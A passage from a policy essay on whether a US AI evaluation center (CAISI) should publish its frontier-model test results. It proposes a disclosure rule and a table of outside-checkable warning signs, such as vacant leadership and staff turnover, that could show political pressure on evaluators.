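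Publishing has support in both American parties. In a letter accompanying his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd accepts that adversaries may try to steal American technology or corrupt its data. He still asks the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers build on its findings and companies use them to avoid unsafe models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that secret decisions are hard to contest, because developers and citizens cannot see the reasons for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

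The administration's own practice weakens the argument for complete silence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the center published its view that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anyone could already download that model, so the center's report gave attackers little new information. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal more. Much of that difference disappears once the developer releases the model, and a short statement of what evaluators tested and concluded would then rarely help an attacker.

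Secrecy also extends beyond test results. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, around the start of November the White House declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement the two had reached after a lawsuit. Publishing the rules for which models to test and what happens after a bad result should be an easier decision than publishing the tests, because the rules contain far fewer dangerous details.

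A workable rule would be to publish the model's name, the dates, the kinds of test and the main conclusion within 30 days of release, and to withhold test questions, unfixed flaws and successful attacks. A few legislators or judges with security clearance should see the withheld material. The body should also publish how many reports it has withheld, so that a reader who sees three reports knows whether the total was three or 40.

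### Warning signs an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see whether a minister has pressured an evaluator, but they can see some of the conditions that make such pressure likely. The table applies five signs to CAISSI as of early December 2026.

| Sign | CAISSI | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant leadership | No permanent director since July | An acting director may be able and well protected |
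| Time since the last published evaluation | 11 weeks for any model, about two years for an American one | The body may be repairing a fault or working in secret |
| Share of major releases tested | Unknown, because it does not publish a list | A high share may consist of rushed tests |
| Staff turnover | Two directors gone within three months, and reports of other departures | Short contracts produce turnover by design |
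| Moves to and from developers | No published count | Some movement brings in skills |

As of September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams and stated that none was hiring. The freeze may be temporary, but with staff also leaving, the center is probably shrinking.

These signs are most useful as trends. UK AISI's pause in its riskiest hacking tests after the July 2026 incident would have looked bad in a count of recent evaluations, although pausing was responsible. A body can prevent such misreadings by explaining a gap when it starts. Turnover also needs to be compared over time. If 30 percent of the technical staff leave each year, and new staff are as likely to leave as veterans, about half of the original team will remain after two years (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), even if the headcount is unchanged.

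The share of releases tested is the hardest sign to manipulate if someone else draws up the list. An auditor or a university could name the major models each quarter, and the body would then report which it had tested before release, which afterwards and which not at all. The reasons for the gaps matter as much as the total. For example, UK AISI could have tested nearly every important model of 2026 and still have missed Mythos 5.1, whose developer was limiting access because of the model's capabilities.

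The body should publish how many people move between evaluators and developers each year, by company and seniority, without names. Ten engineers leaving for ten different companies is normal turnover, but if the head of testing and two deputies join the same developer within months of clearing its model, a parliamentary committee should ask to see the evaluation.
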